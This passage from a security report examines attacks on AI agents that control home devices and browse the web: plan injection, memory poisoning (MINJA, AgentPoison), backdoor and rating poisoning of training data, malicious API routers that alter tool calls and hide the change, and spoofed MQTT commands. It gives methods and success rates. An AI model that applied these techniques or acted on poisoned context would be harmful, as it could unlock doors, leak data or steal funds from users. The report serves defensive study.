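Four of the same researchers then asked whether an agent would be safer if it kept no history between sessions. In the June 2025 study introduced earlier, Patlan and colleagues tested two open-source agents that browse the web for a user. In Browser-use, one controller chooses each step based on the user's goal and the steps so far. Agent-E has a planner, which divides the task into an ordered list of steps, and a separate component that operates the browser. After each step, the planner checks progress against the list and revises the list if necessary.

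Agent-E carries nothing over between sessions, so an attacker can't plant a false conversation from an earlier one. But it has to keep its current plan, P, while it works, so its context is (p, d, k, h, P). Patlan and colleagues' attacker can change only this stored context, and replaces P with P ⊕ δ. They call this plan injection.

They tried three kinds of injection:

- A non-contextual injection adds a step unrelated to the user's task, such as sending a home address to a website during a recipe search.
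- A task-aligned injection adds a step on the same subject, such as recommending a particular grocery app during the recipe search.
- A context-chained injection connects the user's task to the attacker's goal through steps that seem reasonable. A recipe search might lead to nearby restaurants, which gives the agent a reason to look up the user's address and then send it to the attacker's site.

Before measuring these attacks, the researchers defended against prompt injection by putting labels around web content to mark it as data and by adding safety rules to the system prompt. These defences stopped most simple injections from web pages.

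One set of tests measured how Agent-E's resistance depended on the attacker's aim. The researchers ran 15 tasks in each category five times, with GPT-4o as the planner. Task-aligned injections changed the agent's answer to 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones. Even unrelated injections worked on 70.7% of opinion questions, but on none of the factual ones. Task-aligned injections also inserted advertisements 78.7% of the time.

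An agent can check a false fact against a web page or the model's existing knowledge, but it has little to check an opinion against. The same may be true in a home, where a hub could use a sensor to check a claim that the door is locked, but not a claim that the residents like the bedroom cold.

In attacks meant to leak private data, unrelated injections never worked, task-aligned ones worked 35.6% of the time, and chained ones worked 53.3% of the time. The study's abstract gives the difference between the last two as 17.7%, but it is 17.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%. To explain the increase, the researchers compared the wording of the injections with the user's task and the attacker's goal. Chained injections stayed fairly close to both, which they say made the planner less likely to reject them as irrelevant.

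The other set of tests compared altered context with prompt injection on 45 web tasks. The attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address, and a language model adapted each injection to what the agent was doing. With no defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. The defences greatly reduced prompt injection, even when the malicious text appeared every time the agent retrieved a page. A single change to the stored context still worked often:

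| Injection into stored context | Browser-use | Agent-E |
|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 31% | 20.6% |
| Context-chained | 63% | 46% |

Agent-E's planner therefore gave some protection, but much less against a well-connected chain of steps. Patlan and colleagues report that plan injection succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt attacks. They give the same figure for chained injections compared with unrelated ones. The Browser-use results fit that second comparison, since unrelated injections succeeded 19% of the time.

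The defences unsurprisingly did little here, because they labelled web pages as untrusted but left the plan unlabelled. The results are stronger evidence that developers had protected the wrong part of the context than that no warning could help. The models are also old, and the researchers suggest that stronger reasoning models may resist better. The researchers inserted the changes themselves and didn't break into anyone's storage. Agent-E's plan lasts for only one session, so a real attacker would have to change it while the agent was working.

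### Has someone who can edit the storage already won?

An obvious objection is that an attacker with this much access has no need to fool a model. As explained earlier, that is true of someone who controls all the hub's software. But being able to edit a file is a much smaller power than controlling the device, and an agent that acts on the file can make it much more useful to an attacker. For a home hub, the difference would look roughly like this:

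| What the attacker can change | If no agent uses it | If a cloud agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The household notes | A resident may read a false note | The agent may unlock a door or use any other tool it has |
| Conversation history held by a storage service | Someone may read a false conversation | The agent may act on it from every device that loads the history |
| All of the hub's software | The attacker can operate the locks and boiler | The attacker may also reach email or payment accounts through the agent |

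In the last row, altering the history adds little, because the attacker can send the agent new requests in the owner's name. The objection is much weaker in the first two rows, where the attacker has no permission to operate anything and depends on the agent's.

The ElizaOS framework kept private keys, which authorise payments, away from the language model and let only its own software use them. Someone who could write to the conversation database but had no key couldn't make a payment directly, but they could change the stored history to get the agent to make it for them. Protecting the key didn't prevent this, because the agent used it in the normal way for a payment the owner hadn't intended.

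Besides the routes listed earlier, such as unprotected files on the device, several other kinds of limited access could be enough:

- An online database may have the wrong permissions, or an employee may misuse legitimate access to it. Patlan and colleagues note that many ElizaOS bots used online storage.
- An attacker may compromise the middleware, the software that collects the history and passes it to the model. Giovanny and colleagues include this in their threat model.
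- Agents may share a memory, so that an attacker who controls one can write entries that another will read.
- An attacker may be able to change an agent's configuration. The ElizaOS study cites a demonstration on Virtuals, another platform for cryptocurrency agents, that altered the files serving as system prompts so that agents would promote fraudulent tokens. In the notation above, this changes k, the fixed knowledge, and not h.

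Most of this evidence shows that attackers could gain such access, and says little about how often they do.

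## How does poisoned data outlast the request that introduced it?

Injected text can outlast the message that carried it, as when a hub saves part of an invitation as a household note. How long the text lasts, and whom it affects, depends on where it ends up:

| Where the text ends up | How it gets there | Who is affected | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | A message, recording, sign or tool result enters the prompt | The person making the request | End the conversation and delete the source |
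| Memory or a document store | The agent saves or summarises content, or someone adds a poisoned document | Everyone whose agent searches that store | Delete the entry and anything the agent later wrote from it |
| Model weights | A developer trains on poisoned web pages, logs or ratings | Everyone who uses the trained model | Retrain or replace the model |

A device that resends the conversation history keeps injected text in the prompt for the rest of the conversation, even if the device never saves a note.

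### From an email to a household note

Suppose an email that appears to come from a courier says that the household leaves its side door unlocked on Tuesdays. The false sentence could reach the lock like this:

1. A resident asks for a summary of the day's mail, and the hub sends the email to the model.
2. The model writes the summary. Its standing instructions also tell it to save useful facts about the household, so it requests a tool call that adds a note about the side door.
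3. The hub stores the sentence without recording that it came from an email and that no resident had said it. The note has lost its provenance.
4. The next Tuesday, someone mentions that a parcel is due, and the hub's search finds the note.
5. The hub uploads the note with the genuine household notes, and the model returns a tool call to unlock the door.

The attacker has nothing more to do after sending the email.

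### Four ways into an agent's memory

A systematic study from June 2026 by Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identifies four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something. The agent may obey even if the instruction came from a web page and not from the user.
- A standing policy tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model decides what is relevant. A false statement can qualify without containing any command.
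- The agent condenses a long conversation into a summary. An attacker can repeat a claim in different words so that it seems important, and can make the text long enough to trigger the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker introduced. If the agent later refines the procedure, it treats steps that ran without an error as confirmed.

Dash and colleagues tested attacks through these routes on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They assumed the attacker could only place text in content the agent would process. Each of their 3,240 test cases began with a task that exposed the agent to the attacker's text. They checked whether the agent had saved the text, then opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent followed the saved text.

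In the table below, "followed" is the success rate among cases where the agent had saved the text. "Both" is the product of the two rates, which is the share of all cases in which the whole attack worked.

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Followed | Both | Hermes: saved | Followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
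| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact with no command | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Malicious step in a learned procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% | 36% |

Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the large difference between them comes from the surrounding software. The features that help Hermes remember a user's preferences also help an attacker. Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, and loads its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves from its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

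The researchers tested only one model, and other models could give quite different rates. They also supplied emails, Slack messages and web pages as labelled text, whereas a working agent would fetch them through tools. Because the second request was always related to the poisoned entry, the rates are higher than they would be across a typical day's requests, most of which would be unrelated to it.

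### What newer models save and use

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models that were current in spring 2026. They hid text in documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. The attacker controlled only the document and used one template that could carry many false memories.

Some of the false memories were meant to change what an agent did with its tools. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.4 saved 97% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The researchers then mixed false memories with genuine ones and started new conversations, in which a separate model picked out the relevant memories:

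| Later request | False memory retrieved | Followed once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the false memory | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

Across all six models, the full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related, and in at most 5% when it wasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate for related requests, but it still followed 60% of the false memories it was given. Its main protection was refusing to save them, which wouldn't help if a different model had already done so.

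The team also tried some attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The test shows that the method works on products people use, but 96% isn't a typical success rate because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked.

### MINJA: poisoning by asking questions

An attacker may not need to plant a document, only to ask questions as an ordinary user. Dong, Xu and colleagues presented such an attack, MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* in March 2025. It depends on several people sharing one agent, which saves past questions and its reasoning about them, and retrieves similar ones as examples.

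One of their targets was an agent that searches medical records. The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A, and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B and saves the exchange.
2. The attacker asks more questions about A with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The agent finds its earlier answers and keeps making the same substitution.
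3. Eventually the attacker leaves out the claim altogether. The saved record now pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B.
4. When a clinician asks about A, the agent retrieves these records because the questions are similar, and copies their reasoning.

Across agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a poisoned record. The agents then gave the wrong reasoning on 76.8% of the test questions about the attacker's chosen subject.

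Later work suggests that attacks succeed less often than these rates indicate when an agent has an established memory. In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the medical attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and zero, respectively.

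The retest covered only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Dong and colleagues had also added up to 100 legitimate records, and their attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on two of three datasets. But those records were unrelated to the attacker's subject. In the retest, correct records about the same patient competed with the poisoned ones for three places in the prompt, which may be why so few legitimate records made such a difference.

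MINJA also takes work to prepare. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that the attacker must write poisoned text for each question they want to target. To attack a home hub this way, someone would have to be able to talk to it, as a guest can, or have taken over a resident's account. A hotel or office hub that shares one memory among many people would be more exposed.

### AgentPoison: a phrase that retrieves the attacker's records

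Many agents search a store of documents or past cases by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the agent retrieves the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's request. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) exploits this with a trigger, a short phrase that makes the search return the attacker's records.

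To find the trigger t, they searched for a phrase that makes this quantity as small as possible:

U(t) + λ · C(t)

U gets smaller as requests containing the trigger move further from ordinary requests in the embedding space. C gets smaller as the triggered requests move closer to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a tight cluster of triggered requests, far from ordinary ones. The attacker's records contain the same trigger, so they fall in that cluster and become the nearest matches for any request that includes it. The method also checks that the trigger reads naturally and that the retrieved records lead the model to the attacker's chosen action.

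One target was a driving agent with a memory of about 23,000 past experiences. The researchers added 20 poisoned ones, intended to make the vehicle stop suddenly. Across this agent and two others, one for general questions and one for medical records, the search returned only poisoned records in 81.2% of tests. The attack had its full intended effect, such as a collision in the driving simulation, in 62.6% of tests. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval figure is that high. The agents handled requests without the trigger almost as well as before, so an owner would have little reason to suspect an attack.

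These results date from 2024 and cover models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The attacker must be able to add records to the store and get the trigger phrase into the victim's request. Adding records is most plausible when another company hosts the store or when the store copies public pages, and a resident is unlikely to say the phrase by chance. The 2026 attacks on OpenClaw, Hermes and the newer assistants need neither direct access to the store nor a trigger phrase, because the agent saves the false entry itself and an ordinary related request retrieves it.

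Another early attack, which used malicious web pages, had to make the agent save the same text hundreds of times, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). A memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

### Poisoned examples for robot programs

Some developers have a language model write a robot's control program from a few worked examples. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes how an attacker could poison those examples. The model then writes a program with a backdoor, a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions.

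*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors, explains that particular words and visual cues trigger the defect. The attacker prepares the examples by having one language model judge them and another revise them until they work. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights of the model that writes the program.

The poisoned examples affect only one request to the model, but the program made from them stays on the robot. Deleting the examples later won't repair the program, and neither will disconnecting the cloud model if the program can run without it. A developer would have to find and replace every program made from the poisoned examples.

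There is still little research on attacks like this. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems, collected up to August 2026. Most concerned perception or the interfaces that carry out actions, while context and long-term memory received comparatively little attention.

### The chance of at least one harmful action

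A poisoned entry that rarely works can still be dangerous if it stays in memory for long enough. Suppose a hub retrieves a false note in 10% of requests, and the model obeys it in 20% of those. The chance of a harmful action in any one request is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 requests is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

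The chance passes 50% at the 35th request. If someone finds and removes the note after ten requests, it is only about 18%.

The 10% and 20% are made up for illustration, but Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured the equivalent rates for five memory systems in November 2026. They put malicious text into one tool result and then gave the agent, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, a series of ordinary tasks. In the most demanding test, the memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations. Each series had about 21 later tasks on average. The last column shows what the formula above would predict for 21 independent tasks:

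| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks with a harmful action | Series with at least one | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 38% | 12% | 4.7% | 31% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 5% | 29% | 1.5% | 13% | 28% |
| Letta | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 19% | 13% | 2.6% | 22% | 42% |
| Memora | 44% | 12% | 5.3% | 45% | 68% |

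The illustrative 2% is therefore a realistic rate per task, but the formula predicts too many affected series. This is partly because the series ranged from 5 to 60 tasks, and partly because the harmful actions were concentrated in some of them. Mem0, for example, didn't save the poisoned data in about half of the series.

The same would be true of real homes. In an extreme case, a false note might cause a harmful action on every request in 2% of homes and never in the others. The average would still be 2% per request, or two harmful actions per home over 100 requests, but only 2% of homes would ever see one, not 87%. The 87% figure is best understood as the risk in a home where each request carries an independent 2% chance of a harmful action.

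Poison had a stronger effect when the memory held less and all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking. In that setting, 8–21% of later tasks included a harmful action. Tailoring the malicious text to each memory system raised the range to 9–46%.

In the same study, even without tailoring, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved poison got at least some of it from entries that the agent had written or rewritten after the original attack. For example, an agent that obeys a false note may save a record of what it did, and that record can then support the same action next time. Deleting the original note may therefore not remove all of the poison.

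Poisoned data doesn't reliably lose its effect with age either. In a test without the 50 earlier conversations, the effect weakened over time in four of the systems. With Letta, it stayed at around 15% of tasks, even when more than 30 tasks had passed since the attack. Letta includes a core memory in every session, so an entry stored there doesn't have to be found by a search. When the memory already held the earlier conversations, poisoned entries seem to have rarely reached the core, which would explain Letta's zero in the table.

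### From one home's data to everyone's model

The attacks described so far leave the model's weights unchanged, so replacing the memory would remove the poisoned data. But if a provider trains on data from devices, the poisoned data can affect the weights too. A hub's log might contain a false note, the request that retrieved it and the tool call that followed. If the provider selects that log as an example of good behaviour, the next version of the model may learn to make similar calls in homes that never had the note.

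An attacker may need only a small amount of poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

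For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the 0.001% that Vassilev gave in the NIST presentation. But the share is misleading if the number of documents needed stays about the same. As developers collect more data, an attacker has more places to plant documents without needing many more of them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected examples and is closer to how a provider would use device logs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With Llama, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

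None of the backdoors made a model misuse a tool, and a more complex behaviour might need more poisoned examples. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from initial training would survive the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, so a provider can't assume that a few more rounds of ordinary training will remove a backdoor.

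### Ratings as training data

Users can also influence training by rating answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, note that providers often collect ratings from ordinary users and periodically use them to update their models. An attacker can ask the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then give a positive rating whenever it chooses the false one. The random choice matters because a rating has little effect on an answer that the model already gives every time, and the attacker can't rate an answer that never appears.

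The researchers first measured how much this kind of training could change a seven-billion-parameter model if the attacker controlled the training examples directly. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open questions, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. These rates are an upper limit for an ordinary user. The attack also worked with only prompts and ratings, and could teach a model false facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits.

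Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and did not attack a commercial provider. One user could hardly supply 10% of a large provider's ratings, but a few hundred examples might be enough if their number matters more than their share. A provider could limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, so an attacker might need many accounts or many compromised devices.

### Updates trained on the device

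In federated learning, the raw data stays on the device. The provider sends a model to many devices, each trains its copy on local data, and a server combines the changes. If n devices send changes Δ₁ to Δₙ and the server gives them equal weight, the new model is

M + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

When a server updates a shared model by averaging changes from n devices, an attacker who controls one device can train its copy of the model on poisoned data and multiply the resulting change by n. The server then divides by n, so the poisoned change enters the shared model at full strength. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each change, but an attacker with many devices could send a smaller change from each.

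Researchers developed this attack on image classifiers and small models that predict the next word on a phone keyboard. The arithmetic applies to any model, but extending the results to large language models is an inference, whereas the evidence on poisoned documents and ratings comes from language models themselves. The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply here because the server receives only changes to the weights, not the documents that produced them. A hub that only sends requests to a cloud model trains nothing locally, so it can't be used for this attack, although its logs and ratings may still reach the provider's training data.

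## What can be changed on the network between the device, the model and the equipment?

Even if a hub's notes are accurate and the provider's model is sound, someone may be able to change a request on its way to the model or a command on its way back. Encryption normally prevents this. A hub that connects directly to a model provider uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" web addresses, so an outsider on the same wireless network can't read the messages or alter them undetected. But TLS protects a message only as far as the server the hub connects to, and that server may not belong to the provider.

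### Two encrypted connections

Many developers use an API router, a type of intermediary that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to different model providers. A router lets them use many models with one key and switch providers when one fails. It may also be cheaper, or give access in countries where a provider doesn't sell its service. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe how a router handles traffic. With a home hub, the steps would be:

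1. The hub opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends the device context.
2. The router decrypts the request, chooses an account with a provider and attaches that account's key.
3. The router opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider and forwards the request.
4. The provider sends its reply to the router, which decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to the hub.

The router therefore holds both the request and the reply as readable text. Its operator doesn't have to break encryption or forge a certificate, because the hub's owner chose the router as the destination. TLS lets the hub detect changes made to the reply after it leaves the router, but not changes made by the router itself, so it doesn't provide end-to-end integrity. Stricter certificate checks don't help, since they only confirm that the hub has reached the right router.

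A request may also pass through several routers. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller uses a second company's keys, and that company sends the traffic through a large commercial router to the model's host. Each company in the chain can read and change all the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

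It is hard to say how many systems depend on routers. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 25 popular interactive applications accepted a user's own key or a custom server address. The option is therefore common, but this doesn't show that most people use it. The sample also came from the most-used applications on OpenRouter, which is itself a router, so it may favour applications that support routers. A device maker that relays customers' requests through its own servers is in the same technical position as a router, though the owner already has to trust that company for the hub's software.

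### Changing the context or the tool call

An intermediary can change the context on its way up to the model or the tool call on its way down to the hub. For the home hub, the possibilities include:

| What the intermediary changes | Direction | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a safety rule from the standing instructions | Up to the model | The model is more willing to unlock the door |
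| Reports the door as locked when it is open | Up to the model | The model doesn't ask the hub to lock it |
| Adds a forged agreement to the history | Up to the model | The model treats an unsafe action as settled |
| Replaces "lock" with "unlock" | Down to the hub | The door opens although the model chose correctly |
| Adds a second tool call to a genuine one | Down to the hub | The lights go off as requested, and the door also unlocks |
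| Changes the result of the tool call in the next upload | Up to the model | The model never learns that the door is open |

The last change matters because the hub reports its results through the same router. An intermediary that changes traffic in both directions could send the hub and the model conflicting accounts of what happened.

Luo and colleagues compared the two directions using Agent Security Bench, a set of test tasks for agents in ten professional roles. They ran five models behind a router that they controlled:

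| Attack | Tasks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection in the user's request | 42.6% |
| Prompt injection in a tool result | 28.1% |
| Router changes the reply | 89.1% |
| Router changes the request | 98.9% |

Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, whereas a router can change the reply after the model has produced it, so the comparison doesn't show that routers are better at fooling models. The model still had some influence, perhaps because it sees the results of the altered action on its next turn and can object. Changing the reply worked on 61.9% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and on at least 94% with each of the other models.

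Changing the reply was sometimes the stronger attack. Luo and colleagues also had agents fix bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, while the router tried to insert a security flaw that the public tests wouldn't detect. The code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases when the router changed the reply, 55.6% when it changed the request and 10.5% with no attack. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests had the flaw when the router changed the reply, and none did when it changed the request.

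An intermediary can also hide what it has done. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested four methods. The router could replace the whole reply, add a malicious tool call to it, or add the call and have a language model rewrite the explanation to match. In the most elaborate method, the router generates a new reply one token at a time, using two copies of the same model. One copy sees only the original task, and the other also sees the malicious call and an instruction to include it. In simplified form, the router picks each token from the mixture

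0.75 · P(token with the attack) + 0.25 · P(token without it)

Nothing visible in the resulting text separates the genuine parts from the inserted ones. A home hub could likewise tell the resident that the door is locked while the tool call unlocks it.

### What 428 routers did

These experiments show what a malicious router could do. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious routers already in operation. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

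The researchers registered an account with each router and sent it tasks from a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code could do no real damage. The tasks naturally led to commands for running programs, installing packages and handling files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

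They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any activity on them shows that someone copied them:

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon Web Services key | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

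Two of the free routers hid their attacks. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project used the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would miss both. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so the nine found injecting code, about 2% of the sample, are a minimum.

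An honest operator can expose users too. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly protected relays as decoys. Other people added the decoys to working routes, and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed through them. In 401 of these, the agent was already running commands without asking. The researchers could have changed what those agents did, although the users had probably never heard of the decoys. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026, attackers published credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a widely used program for running a router. People who run their own router therefore avoid an outside operator but still risk using compromised software.

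The 2% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary deployments. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and that two open-source templates dominated the free routers. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Its definition of a router includes managed cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, but that isn't evidence about whether they tamper with traffic. All the test tasks involved programming, so the study provides no example of a router attacking a home device. A person who buys a hub that connects directly to a large provider faces a different and probably much smaller risk than someone who configures the hub to use a free router from a public list.

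### Checking replies on the device

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user could install without help from the provider. A policy gate, ordinary code that checks each tool call against fixed rules before it runs, blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scored each call on features such as risky commands. The third, a permanent log, helps with an investigation but doesn't block anything.

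| Defence | Changed commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Attacks with hidden triggers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

The researchers generated these test cases themselves, so the rates may not apply to real traffic. Attackers who knew the gate's rules also got past it every time, for example by putting the malicious file on an approved site. When the researchers tuned the screening to give 1% false alarms, it caught 43.5% of changed commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

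Fu and colleagues got much weaker results from a similar gate. In each test, they inserted 400 malicious tool calls into each of three programming tasks. Their list of approved sites and packages stopped 31% to 44% of these 1,200 attempts, depending on how the router disguised the attack. Many of the attacks, such as adding a bug to a file, involved no site or package to check against the list. A home hub has the same problem, because "unlock the front door" is an ordinary command to an approved device.

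The researchers also tested the built-in protections of four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. None blocked any of the malicious calls, either in modes where the user had switched off approval or in the more restrictive modes tested. In Claude Code's planning mode, for instance, the only safeguard against changing files is an instruction to the model, which can't stop a call that the router inserts. The researchers didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the 0% result doesn't show that human approval is ineffective.

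Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router. The review is therefore useful only if it uses a different route. When Fu and colleagues gave a separate reviewer a direct connection to its provider, it stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls. It also blocked harmless calls, and with one of the four reviewing models, these made up more than half of the blocked calls in two of the tests.

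These checks fall short because the device has no original to compare the reply with. In Luo and colleagues' prototype, the provider's server signs each tool call and the device rejects any call that has changed. However, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider offering such signatures. Anthropic's signatures on Claude's reasoning, described earlier, don't solve this because the provider checks them, not the hub.

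Xie and colleagues tried to make the router trustworthy. Their system, AEGIS, handles readable traffic inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware-isolated memory and processing that the machine's operating system can't read or change. Before sending anything, software on the user's device checks that the TEE is running the expected code. AEGIS blocked all the router attacks they tried and added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages. Somebody also has to inspect the expected code to establish that it is safe. Both the router's operator and the user have to install AEGIS, so it can't protect someone whose operator refuses.

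### Messages inside the home

A command that reaches the home unchanged may still have to pass from the agent to the equipment. At Imperial College London, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied that part of the path in a system they used every day. Three computers ran OpenClaw agents and controlled five lights, three switches and a few other devices, including a camera and motion sensors:

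| Computer | Job | Model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Mac mini | Coordinates the agents and relays their messages | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Android phone | Works as a mobile agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Intel mini PC | Passes commands to Home Assistant | GPT-5.2 |

The agents communicated through MQTT, a protocol that many smart-home products use for short messages. Every device connects to a central program called a broker. A sender publishes each message under a topic, such as "hall light commands", and the broker delivers it to every program subscribed to that topic. The sender and receiver never connect to each other, so the receiver can't tell from the connection which program sent a message. In this system, it had to rely on a name that the sender included in the message.

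This worked well while every agent was honest. All 100 commands the researchers checked included the sender, time, action and an identifying number. The researchers then tried four attacks: a message with no sender, one with another agent's name, a copy of an old command, and a message sent directly to a safety-related topic. The broker accepted all four. None of the messages carried a signature, and nothing checked whether a command was new, so a genuine "unlock" command from yesterday could work again today.

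The broker was on a private encrypted network, so to send these messages an attacker would need stolen credentials, physical access to one of the computers, or a malicious program on one of them. Encryption didn't help once the attacker was inside, for much the same reason that it doesn't protect a user from a router. It protected each message on its way to and from the broker but didn't establish who had the right to send it.

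MQTT brokers can restrict which topics each client uses, but the one Zhan and colleagues tested had no such rules. They also found no message signing in the agent software they used. They didn't test any fixes. Their result shows that a default setup was unsafe, but it doesn't show that MQTT is inherently unsafe.

An incident in February 2026 showed the risk of missing restrictions. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer a DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller and extracted its security token, but DJI's servers treated the token's holder as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to the Fortune article *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Azdoufal could open live camera feeds, turn on microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the problem instead of exploiting it.

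According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's MQTT broker didn't limit each customer to the topics for their own device. DJI sent out fixes on 8 and 10 February, but at least one other vulnerability was still open on 17 February. TechSpot reported that DJI said its devices encrypted their communications, but encryption doesn't stop a server from giving data to the wrong customer. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated, but the breach involved no prompt injection.

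### Is there time to stop a false command?

Zhan and colleagues measured how quickly a safety monitor could find out about a command. Home Assistant confirmed the change an average of 117 milliseconds after an agent sent the command, and 95% of the 150 trials took less than 152 milliseconds. Sending the message to the broker took an average of 36 milliseconds. Home Assistant spent the rest of the time checking the device, switching it and checking it again.

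They compare this with the roughly 500 milliseconds a door lock takes to move, and conclude that software could intervene in time. Motorised valves take one to two seconds, which leaves more time, but solid-state relays (a type of electronic switch) take less than five milliseconds, which leaves none.

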